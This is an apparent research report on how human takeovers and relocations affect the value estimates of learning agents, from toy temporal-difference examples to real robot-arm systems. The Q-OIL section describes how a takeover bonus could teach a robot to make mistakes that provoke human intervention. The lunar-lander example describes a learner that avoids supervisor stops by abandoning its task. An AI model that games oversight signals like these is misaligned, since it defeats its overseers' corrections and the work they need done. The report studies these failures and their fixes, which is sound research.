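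| Share of steps that start in A | θ after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.17 |
| 20% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 61 |
| 100% | 22,000 |

The estimate grows if more than about a third of the steps start in A. With γ = 0.99, about 4 percent is enough, because steps from B then lower θ much more slowly.

The robot's estimates would not diverge here if the operator didn't report the moves to it. If the operator moved it during every step, it would record "A, reward 0, A", and each update would multiply θ by 0.99. These false records give the correct values only because every reward is 0, which makes the disturbed values 0 too. But they keep the estimates finite because the robot updates each state as often as it uses that state's estimate as a target.

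### How often an overseer can safely intervene

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 that temporal-difference learning converges with probability 1 if the agent learns on-policy, meaning that it updates states in proportion to how often the policy it is evaluating visits them in the long run. The proof requires suitable step sizes and value estimates that are linear, meaning weighted sums of fixed features of the state.

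Sutton and colleagues give a short proof of the stability part, which also provides a test for other visiting frequencies. Let d(s) be the share of updates that start in state s. Learning is stable, whatever the features, if every state s′ satisfies

$$d(s')\;\ge\;\gamma\sum_s d(s)\,P(s'\mid s)$$

The sum on the right is how often s′ occurs as a next state, so the learner must update each state at least γ times as often as it uses that state's estimate as a target. An agent that nobody moves meets this condition easily, because it leaves each state as often as it enters it.

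The test gives a simple limit for announced relocations. Suppose that after every step, the overseer moves the robot with the same probability p, and the robot starts a new record wherever it lands. With probability 1 − p it continues from the state it reached, so d(s′) is at least 1 − p times the sum. The test is therefore satisfied whenever

$$p\le 1-\gamma$$

With γ = 0.9, the overseer can move the robot to any destination after up to one step in ten without making learning unstable. With γ = 0.99, the limit is one step in a hundred. Beyond the limit, whether learning stays stable depends on the features. With A and B, it stays stable until the overseer moves the robot after about a third of its steps.

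The limit doesn't cover Q-learning, which is off-policy. Sutton and colleagues cite counterexamples from Baird (1995) in which Q-learning with linear estimates diverges. The limit doesn't cover neural networks either, because they aren't linear. *Should All Temporal Difference Learning Use Emphasis?* (2019) reruns an example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy in which even on-policy learning makes the estimates of a nonlinear function spiral outward. So for a network, p ≤ 1 − γ is a reasonable guide but not a guarantee.

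### Known repairs

Sutton and colleagues propose emphatic temporal-difference learning, which changes how much each update counts. The weight of the update at time t is

$$F_t=1+\gamma\,\rho_{t-1}F_{t-1}$$

where ρ is the probability that the evaluated policy would take the recorded action, divided by the probability that the agent took it. In their version of the example, the agent moves at random between A and B but wants to know the value of always heading for B. Ordinary learning gives both states a weight of 0.5 and diverges. Emphatic learning gives A 0.5 and B 9.5, and θ shrinks to 0. No weighting can help, however, if the operator never lets the robot take a step from B.

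Gradient-TD methods would bring θ to 0 even from steps out of A alone, because they take into account that a change in θ also moves the target. They need a second set of parameters with its own step size, which the designer must tune for each problem. The survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) still names two of these methods, GTD2 and TDC, as the remedies for off-policy divergence.

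Other repairs have larger drawbacks. Least-squares methods are fairly robust, but their computation per step grows with the square of the number of parameters. Reweighting the agent's whole history to match the evaluated policy works in theory, but the weights vary enormously, as they did in Armstrong's analysis of interrupted runs. A designer can also restrict the learner to functions that only average, like the shared number for cells 4 and 5. The estimates then can't diverge, but they can still be badly wrong, as in the corridor example.

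### Learning in one place and forgetting another

A network's estimates can also get worse without diverging. Researchers call it interference when learning about one region damages the estimates for another. Moving the agent can cause interference just by changing where the agent spends its time.

*Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows this with two unconnected rooms, each a 20-by-20 grid. In room one the agent should head for the bottom right corner, and in room two for the top left. Its input always includes which room it is in. A third of the way through training, the experimenters teleport it from room one to room two. A DQN agent's performance in room one then collapses completely as it learns about room two. A simpler Q-learner that uses separate features for each room still performs well in both.

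The effect also occurs in less artificial tasks. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, looked for it within single games. In Montezuma's Revenge, a version of Rainbow with an extra reward for exploration got stuck at about 6,600 points. The researchers gave a second agent its own network and started each of its runs where the first agent had got stuck. The second agent reached up to 14,500 points. They repeated this across the whole Atari collection with the standard Rainbow agent, starting the second agent from the point where the first had reached its highest score.

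| Change | Median improvement over Rainbow |
|---|---|
| Second agent, one starting position | 25.0% |
| Second agent, several starting positions | 11.9% |
| One agent, twice the training | 3.3% |
| One agent, twice the network capacity | 7.4% (main text) or none (appendix) |

The older DQN agent showed a median improvement of 17 percent with a second agent. The comparison doesn't fully isolate interference, because the second agent has a separate network but also spends all its time in the late game, while an agent that trains for longer still has to play the early game in every run. However, Fedus and colleagues point out that in Montezuma's Revenge the first agent's replay memory already contained experience from beyond the point where it got stuck.

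In their other, more direct test, they divided four games into segments by score, trained the network on one segment at a time, and measured how the temporal-difference errors changed in the others. In Pong, training on one segment generally reduced the errors everywhere. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors in all the others. Breakout also showed interference, and training on late segments damaged early ones more than the reverse. So an overseer who keeps a robot in one area may improve or damage its estimates elsewhere, depending on the task.

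Liu and colleagues later developed a measure of interference that can be used while the agent is learning. After each update, they check whether the average squared temporal-difference error on a varied sample of stored steps has risen. They average the increases over each stretch of training, then report the mean of the worst tenth of these averages. They applied the measure to 720 agents, half with target networks, on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm. Among the agents with target networks, those with more interference tended to fall further from their best performance. Larger hidden layers tended to increase interference, and target networks reduced it.

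They also tried training the network so that several future updates would do little damage. This reduced interference and made learning more stable, whereas drawing 10 to 40 times as many stored steps per update didn't help in the same way. The agents in these experiments kept their behaviour fixed for 100 to 400 steps at a time, which DQN doesn't do. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other factors also contributed to the drops in performance.

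### Relocation as a way to explore

Fedus and colleagues' second agent made progress because someone put it in a useful place. Researchers have long moved agents for this purpose. In Monte Carlo exploring starts, every run begins with a randomly chosen state and action, so the agent tries actions it would never reach through its own behaviour.

For decades, nobody knew whether this method always finds the best policy, even when a table stores the values. Wang and Ross (2020), in *On the Convergence of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm*, proved that it does if the best policy never visits a state twice in the same run. The cliff exercise and blackjack both meet this condition.

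The agent's value estimates can go wrong in other tasks. In *Exploring Starts Are Not Enough*, Oliviers and Vinnicombe (2026) construct a loop of three states where moving on gives a reward of 1 and staying gives 0. They choose a tenth of the starting points completely at random and the rest according to the agent's current estimates. In 99.6 percent of runs from one set of initial estimates, the estimates for both actions in every state converged to about 1.6, although always moving is worth about 5.3.

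The step sizes cause this problem. The agent starts with the better action more often overall, so that action's step size shrinks faster. Whenever the agent finds the best policy, the worse action's value estimate gets larger updates, catches up with the better action's estimate and overtakes it. Oliviers and Vinnicombe prove that, in the version that updates only the starting pair, the problem disappears if the designer divides a common step size by the probability of choosing that action in that state.

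Tabular Q-learning doesn't have this problem because its target, unlike a Monte Carlo return, doesn't depend on the agent's current policy. An overseer who chooses destinations based on the robot's current estimates could therefore mislead a Monte Carlo learner even if every move is announced.

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) illustrates how good starting points can help with a line of states where two actions lead away from the goal and one leads toward it. With 50 states, an agent that acts at random needs more than 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal from the far end. If it can start anywhere on the line, some of its runs begin next to the goal.

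They call the probabilities of the starting points a restart distribution, μ. Their algorithm improves the policy in small steps until no available change would gain more than a small amount ε on average, over the states the agent visits after its restarts. The remaining loss from the task's normal starting point is then at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_s\frac{d^*(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

where d*(s) is the discounted share of time that the best policy spends in state s, and values are scaled to the same range as single rewards. Suppose the best policy spends a fifth of its time in a doorway. If one restart in ten begins there, the ratio for the doorway is 2. If only one in a hundred does, it is 20, and if none do, this bound is useless. Kakade and Langford suggest choosing μ from prior knowledge of where a good policy goes.

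They also warn that when the agent can represent only some policies, the one that does best from the restart points may do poorly from the normal starting point. The same kind of compromise distorted the shared estimate for cells 4 and 5.

In a simulator, the agent can also return to exactly the same state many times. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) notes that Go-Explore, a program that did very well on hard Atari games including Montezuma's Revenge, relies on this. In *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) prove that such resets make more tasks learnable. Their agent may return to any state it has already seen, but the policy it learns must work without resets.

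Resets help because an agent can't tell from a single step whether a surprising result means its estimate is wrong or the environment is random. After a reset, it can repeat the same action in the same state and average the results. The main algorithm, SimGolf, needs only a set of candidate value functions that includes the correct one, whereas earlier methods without resets needed much stronger assumptions. The task must also have low coverability, meaning that some single distribution over states and actions gives reasonable weight to every state and action that any policy might visit often. SimGolf would take too much computation in practice, but Mhammedi and colleagues also give a more efficient algorithm that requires a stronger version of this condition.

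### Starting language models partway through a solution

Recent work applies the same idea to language models. When a model learns to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, its state is the text so far, and its reward usually depends on the final answer. A common method called GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, so the model learns nothing from a hard problem if every attempt fails. The trainer can give the model part of a correct solution and let it continue from there.

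Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) explain the benefit with a calculation in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*. If a solution has n steps and the model gets each right with probability p, a full attempt succeeds with probability pⁿ. For 16 steps and p = 0.5, one attempt in 65,536 succeeds. If the trainer reveals everything except the last step, half of the attempts succeed. Once the model has learned that step, the trainer reveals one step less, and so on back to the beginning.

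In a test with 16 dependent steps, a small Llama model learned the whole task this way in fewer than 700 training iterations. Supervised training followed by ordinary reinforcement learning never got beyond the 0.1 reward for correct formatting. On pairs of school mathematics problems joined together, a larger model reached 49.2 percent with partial solutions. It reached 42.7 percent with supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, and 0 percent with reinforcement learning alone. The method made no difference when the model could already solve nearly all the training problems.

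*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) similarly adapts the length of the revealed part. The model had less text to write in each attempt, so the method went through the training problems about 2.1 times on the same computing budget that ordinary GRPO used to go through them once.

Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, trained a Llama model on 1,000 problems it had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. They gave it 40 to 80 percent of a correct solution, mixed in some problems without help, and excluded the supplied text from the updates. When the model attempted the training problems without help, its final accuracy was about 45 percentage points above the strongest alternative for the same amount of computing. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition not used in training, the share of problems it solved in a single attempt rose from 38.2 to 61.3 percent.

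Training on these altered starting points could in principle favour a model that is good only at finishing solutions. Setlur and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen at the optimum if the model can represent a single best policy that could have written all the partial solutions. Such a policy does as well as possible from both the original and the altered starting points, so there is no trade-off between them.

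Sharing parameters even helped. Models trained only on partly solved problems also got better at solving them from the beginning. This would be impossible with a table, because the early states would never be updated. The improvement was slower when the model saw only very long partial solutions. In a related test, the experimenters placed a different problem and its solution before the problem the model had to solve. Training then improved performance on both problems if they were related, but not if they were unrelated.

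The quality of the starting point also matters. *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) found that models reason much better when they continue from the opening of a correct answer, and substantially worse from the opening of an incorrect one.

### What separates help from harm

In all the successful cases, the learner treats the move as a new start. Setlur and colleagues' model, for example, is not rewarded or penalized for text it didn't write. The same was true when the operator kept returning the robot from B to A, but the estimates still diverged.

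That operator gave the robot no experience from B, the state whose estimate it relied on. Helpful starts cover the states that a good policy passes through, and Kakade and Langford's ratio measures this coverage. Overseers usually choose where to move an agent for reasons other than coverage. If an overseer always carries a robot back to its charging station, the robot learns a lot about the area around the station and little about the places where it works.

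For a learner that bootstraps with shared parameters, it also matters how long the operator lets the robot continue after each start. If the operator put it in A and B equally often but moved it again after every step, θ would still grow about sixfold in 100 steps. If the operator let it continue for ten steps on average, in line with the limit of 1 − γ, θ would shrink wherever the runs began.

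## What happens when humans take over robots that are still learning?

Suppose a robot arm is about to miss the socket it should plug a cable into. An operator uses a joystick to steer the gripper back above the socket, then lets go, and the robot continues from there. This intervention is called a takeover, and the moment the robot regains control is the handback. The robot might never have reached its handback position by itself. If it is still learning, the takeover becomes part of its data.

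### Steering by joystick and moving by hand

Most takeovers are a series of forced actions. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical set-up, in which the operator steers with a SpaceMouse, a knob that can be pushed in any direction, and the operator's commands replace those of the robot's policy. The program logs the operator's commands, so each record shows what the arm did and where that led. Handing control back adds no false record either, because the robot's next step starts where the operator's last one ended.

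Relocations happen mainly between runs, when the supervisor puts the robot and the objects back by hand. The program ends the run before these moves, so it only has to avoid treating a timeout as a failure. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this by treating step limits as truncations. Relocations during a run are easy to overlook because the state includes the objects as well as the robot. If an operator puts a dropped plug back in the gripper while the program is recording, the program logs a jump that no command caused.

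Humanoid robots are harder to take over. In *ROVE* (2026), the supervisor pauses a humanoid that is about to fail, and an operator in a motion-capture suit copies its pose before taking control. The program later cuts the pause from the record. This is harmless if nothing moves during the pause. But if a slice of bread slips out of the robot's hand, the bread's position jumps in the shortened record, and nothing marks the cut.

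### How HIL-SERL learns from a correction

HIL-SERL, a 2025 system for training robots with human corrections, is the usual baseline in this field. Its actor network chooses the robot's commands, and its critic network estimates the value of a command given the camera images and sensor readings.

HIL-SERL keeps two memories: the first starts with human demonstrations, and the second collects everything that happens during training. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *UniIntervene++* that the system stores each correction in both memories and trains on a mixture of the two. Its learning algorithm, RLPD, draws half of each batch from each memory, so human-controlled steps make up a much larger share of the training data than of the robot's time. If the operator controls a third of the steps and the first memory holds only human steps, about two thirds of each batch comes from human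 control. With a neural network, this imbalance can affect the value estimates as well as how quickly the robot learns them.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, give the target toward which the critic moves its estimate:

$$y = r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

Here π(s′) is the command the robot's current policy would choose in the next state, even if the operator is about to choose a different one. Safe Sarsa uses the same kind of target. When the values are stored in a table, this keeps forced actions from distorting the estimates, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

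A robot arm doesn't meet that condition. Suppose the robot makes a mistake that leaves its gripper stuck. In the stuck position, the operator's command is worth 0.9 and the robot's own command is worth 0, so the mistake is worth 0 to a robot that can't free itself. But the operator always steps in at this point, so the robot never tries its own command there. The network has to extrapolate that command's value from other data, and the closest data is the operator's success from the same position. If the network gives the robot's command half of the operator's 0.9, then with γ = 0.9 it values the mistake at 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.41.

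That estimate of 0.81 for the mistake is too high only until the robot learns to free itself with the operator's command, after which it is correct.

A learner that uses whole returns makes a larger error. It would value the mistake at 0.81 from the start, because the return after the mistake includes the operator's success. Luo and colleagues point out this problem in Max-Q, a method that trains its critic on recorded returns.

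### Do critics overrate the steps before a takeover?

There is some direct evidence that a critic can overrate a robot's actions shortly before a human takes over. Liu and colleagues found this in HIL-SERL's critic when they compared its estimates with the returns that followed in 20 episodes, which is a small sample. The size of the error also depends on which returns are used. A return that includes a rescue counts the operator's work as the robot's, so the error would look smaller than it is for a robot working alone.

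Their method, PACT, tries to correct the error. A separate network learns from demonstrations to estimate how far the task has progressed. If its estimate drops before a takeover, the program marks that stretch as a likely mistake. It then compares the critic's estimates for the robot's command and the operator's command at the moment of takeover, s_h:

$$A=\max\big(Q(s_h,a_{\text{robot}})-Q(s_h,a_{\text{human}}),\,0\big)$$

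The program subtracts A from the critic's targets for the marked stretch, with more weight on the later steps.

This correction works only if the critic assigns a higher value to the robot's command than to the operator's. In the stuck gripper example, the critic assigns 0.9 to the operator's command and 0.45 to the robot's, so A is 0 and the mistake keeps its inflated value of 0.41.

PACT still did much better than HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real robot arm. Average success rose from 58.0 to 82.5 percent, and success on the hardest task, an assembly, rose from 10.0 to 62.5 percent. But PACT also trains the actor to copy the operator's corrections and to avoid the commands they replaced, so the difference in success doesn't show how much the corrected values contributed.

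Luo and colleagues use a different correction, ReF-HIL, which first learns a reference policy and its values from successful human experience. For up to ten of the robot's steps before each takeover, it then trains the critic to rate the robot's action below the reference action in the same state. The operator can also mark a state as hopeless, and the critic then learns to value it as a state from which the task is never finished. For the stuck gripper, such a mark would supply the information missing from the robot's records. Across five tasks, the robot first reached 90 percent success after 18 to 63 minutes of training and ended with success rates of 91.7 to 100 percent. These figures don't measure how accurate the values were.

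Both methods assume that the operator knows better than the robot, which is often doubtful. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three tasks, and judged every command by the value estimates of a well-trained reference policy. The human command was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections. On average, a correction left the robot needing 3.16 times as many steps to reach the goal as the best command would have, compared with 1.91 times for a human demonstration. In 30.1 percent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal than when the takeover began. So if PACT finds that the critic rates the robot's command above the operator's, that rating may be correct.

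The same study found that people seldom react to a single bad command. The robot's commands were about equally good whether or not someone was about to intervene, but its progress had usually stalled over the preceding steps. This makes no difference when actions are forced on a learner that stores its values in a table, because Orseau and Armstrong's proof allows interruptions to depend on the past, but it does make it harder to decide which steps to blame.

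### Rewarding and punishing takeovers

Some methods turn the takeover itself into a reward or a penalty. The critic may then spread this signal to earlier states, which creates a new source of error.

Teegavarapu and colleagues want the robot to explore the places where operators take it, so their method, Q-OIL, adds a bonus to every human-controlled step. With a single critic, this bonus would teach the robot to make mistakes that lead to takeovers. Suppose the bonus is 0.1, γ is 0.99, and the operator keeps control for 20 steps. The discounted bonuses then total 1.82 at the start of the takeover, while completing the task gives a reward of only 1. Bootstrapping would pass this value back to the mistakes that made the operator step in.

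Q-OIL therefore uses two critics. The task critic learns from the task reward alone. The optimistic critic, which guides the actor, uses the target

$$y_{\text{opt}}=r+\text{bonus}+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

The value of the next state comes from the task critic, so each human-controlled step gains only its own 0.1, and the steps before the takeover gain nothing. The two critics become more similar as takeovers become rarer.

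Teegavarapu and colleagues examined value estimates in a toy task where a Q-learner crosses a 20-by-20 grid with help from an imperfect expert. With a single critic, the bonus spread to every state the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck. With two critics, the values rose steadily toward the goal. These results don't show that ordinary HIL-SERL has the same problem, because it has no such bonus. The Q-OIL paper acknowledges that a neural network spreads the bonus to similar situations, which could include those just before a takeover.

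Experiments on larger tasks measured success and human effort. In simulation, Q-OIL performed about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the version with one critic got worse as the bonus grew. A two-armed robot trained with Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts. The strongest alternative, which combined reinforcement learning with imitation of the corrections, never succeeded.

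*How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents WHIRL, a system meant to keep a robot away from places where an operator would step in. WHIRL trains a network to predict the probability of a takeover at the next step, using data from a foot pedal that the operator presses to signal each takeover.

WHIRL uses this prediction as a penalty for the actor but leaves it out of the critic's target. WHIRL explains that the prediction describes the operator's behaviour, not the cost of the task. Including it in the critic's target would let the operator's habits spread through the value estimates. In this report's terms, the aim is for the critic to learn undisturbed values while the robot still behaves cautiously. The separation isn't complete, because the penalty influences the actor's commands, which the critic evaluates.

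On a robot hand with 16 joints, WHIRL picked up and placed an object in 27 of 30 attempts, compared with 18 for a similar learner that had human corrections but no predictive model. When the robot had to open a drawer, put something in and close it again, WHIRL succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts and the other learner in 12. The operator was not allowed to help during these tests. Each result comes from one training run with one operator. The comparison measures only task success and human effort, so it doesn't show whether the critic's values were more accurate. It also adds the whole predictive model at once, so it doesn't show whether keeping the takeover prediction out of those values mattered.

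*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows that a learner trained only to avoid interventions may fail to do its task. In the paper's example, a supervisor stops a simulated lunar lander if it descends too fast near the ground. A learner whose only reward was a penalty for each stop avoided the ground altogether. It landed successfully when it was also kept close to an earlier policy that already had some knowledge of the task.

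ROVE's reward treats a takeover much like a failure. The robot gets −1 for each step and −500 if it fails by itself. If an operator takes over, the robot gets the −500 once the operator has adjusted to its pose and starts to make progress. Suppose the robot acts for 100 steps, the operator needs 30 steps to adjust, and the recovery takes another 60. The return is about −690 from the start of the run and about −60 from the start of the recovery. The penalty keeps the operator's success from making the robot's earlier mistake look good. It may overcorrect, since the robot would score higher, about −600, if it failed alone after 100 steps.

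When the critic in ROVE combines these returns, it gives more weight to the better outcomes seen from similar states. A state from which the robot often succeeds can therefore keep a high value despite some takeovers.

*ROVE* also compares the value estimates of two critics, one trained with videos of people doing the task and one without, on a recorded attempt to erase a whiteboard. The critic trained without the videos overrated states in which the robot had erased only part of the writing, while the other critic's estimates followed the visible progress more closely. The comparison uses a single recording and judges the estimates against visible progress, not measured returns. The error also concerns half-finished work in general, not specifically the moments before a takeover. Over three rounds of training, success rose from 45.0 to 80.0 percent at erasing the whiteboard and from 56.7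 to 86.7 percent at putting bread into a toaster.

### What the robot learns about places the operator avoids

Operators also influence the value estimates through where they take the robot. *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Agent Guidance* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human operator with a vision-language model, a program that interprets images and text. A separate detector compares the robot's behaviour with demonstrations and calls the model only when the robot strays too far from them. The model then suggests positions to move to, or confines the robot to a box around the relevant objects.

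Chen and colleagues mapped the critic's value estimates for different gripper positions while a robot learned to insert a USB plug. With HIL-SERL, the estimates were high in a narrow corridor leading to the socket and near zero on either side. With the vision-language model, the area of high values was much wider. Chen and colleagues attribute the narrow corridor to human operators, who demonstrate only the most direct paths. In a test that started outside the corridor, the robot trained with HIL-SERL froze, while the one trained with the vision-language model moved back toward the socket and inserted the plug.

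The maps show estimates but don't compare them with returns, so the low values aren't necessarily wrong. If a robot freezes whenever it starts in a certain place, a value near zero is correct for its current policy, though too low for what it could learn to do there. The robot then has little to guide it back, much like an agent whose overseer always returns it to the same few states.

The robot also performed better at its tasks with the vision-language model. It reached 100 percent success at USB insertion within 8 minutes. It took 42 minutes to reach 90 percent at hanging a decorative knot on a hook, and HIL-SERL had not succeeded once by then. Each success rate comes from only ten trials.

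### When a program decides to take over

*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses value estimates to decide when a takeover is necessary. Its program steps in when the value has failed to rise for several steps. A low value alone isn't enough, since a robot often passes through difficult positions on its way to success. The program then looks up a similar situation in its memory, picks a promising state that followed, and steers the robot toward it. The robot gets there by carrying out and logging commands, so this is a series of forced actions rather than a relocation.

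A value function that triggers takeovers and also learns from them could reinforce its own errors. Deng and colleagues avoid this by training the monitoring value function in advance and freezing it. Experience then can't correct it, and they warn that a badly calibrated one may trigger takeovers too early or too late. In the two successful episodes they show, the estimated value stayed low until the program took over, then rose until the task was complete. These examples show how the trigger works but not how accurate the estimates are, and they concern the monitor, not the critic that trains the robot.

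UniIntervene++ lets the monitor learn during training. A scheduler chooses between the robot's own policy, a controller that steers the robot back to a demonstrated path, and a program written for the task. The scheduler has its own value network, and the penalty for calling for help is applied only there. The robot's critic is still trained on the original task reward, as in WHIRL.

The scheduler also sets aside periods in which the robot must act without automated help. Lin and colleagues introduced these periods to measure the robot's current ability. They also let the robot try its own commands when it would otherwise get help, much as the agent in Orseau and Armstrong's scheme sometimes ignores the button.

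The table shows how PACT, UniIntervene and UniIntervene++ each performed against HIL-SERL on five real-robot tasks in the papers that introduced them. The tasks differ between studies, so the rows aren't comparable with one another.

| Study | Success, HIL-SERL → new method | Steps under human control | Check of value estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (PACT) | 58.0% → 82.5% | 47.1% → 32.3% | compared with returns in 20 episodes |
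| Deng and colleagues (UniIntervene) | 81% → 88% | 34.3% → 14.6% | monitor's estimates shown for two episodes |
| Lin and colleagues (UniIntervene++) | 83.7% → 89.7% | 54.0% → 0.8% | none for the robot's critic |

In the last row, humans were hardly involved, but they and the automated help together controlled the robot for 56 percent of the training steps. The program stores these steps in both memories, as HIL-SERL does with human corrections, so any bias from giving corrected steps extra weight would remain.

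### Trouble after the handback

A takeover can also harm a robot that has finished learning. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated drone that flies to a destination while avoiding ten other aircraft. Its sensors show only some of the traffic, and the destination is often hidden, so its policy uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Sometimes a supervisor overrides the drone's steering for a second or two and then hands back control.

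During the override, the memory continued to update, but on a flight path the policy didn't choose. Afterwards, the memory contained less usable information about the drone's situation. A wrong turn based on this memory then led to more unfamiliar observations, which prolonged the problem.

The researchers put the memory from an interrupted flight into an otherwise identical uninterrupted one, to separate the memory's effect from that of the drone's new position. This alone raised the later collision rate by 4.6 percent. The changed position also contributed to the harm in ordinary interrupted flights. One long override was worse than several short ones. A single 20-step override caused about 48 percent of the flights that would otherwise have succeeded to fail, compared with about 30 percent for four five-step overrides.

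Erasing the memory when control returned to the policy made collisions more frequent, because it also removed useful information. Conrad and colleagues had more success with three new network designs, which receive the command that the policy proposed and a signal that a supervisor has replaced it. At best, collisions after interruptions fell by 74 percent, from 15 to 4 percent of flights, and mission failures caused by interruptions fell by 69 percent, from 23 to 7 percent. In a smaller test with a human operator, such failures fell from about 65 percent to between 21 and 25 percent. All the tests used a simplified two-dimensional simulation.

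This harm is different from damage to value estimates during training. The drone's critic helps train the policy but doesn't steer the drone in flight, so a policy trained with perfectly accurate values could still be confused after a handback. The confusion also ends with the flight, because the memory resets before the next one, whereas a wrong value estimate stays until new experience corrects it.

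The study doesn't test whether overrides during training made the critic less accurate. Its training method excludes overridden steps from the direct update of the policy's commands, since the policy didn't choose what the drone did in those steps. The critic still learns from the returns of the whole flight, including the parts the supervisor flew. Its value estimates therefore include the effects of overrides by design, which is reasonable if supervisors will keep stepping in after training.
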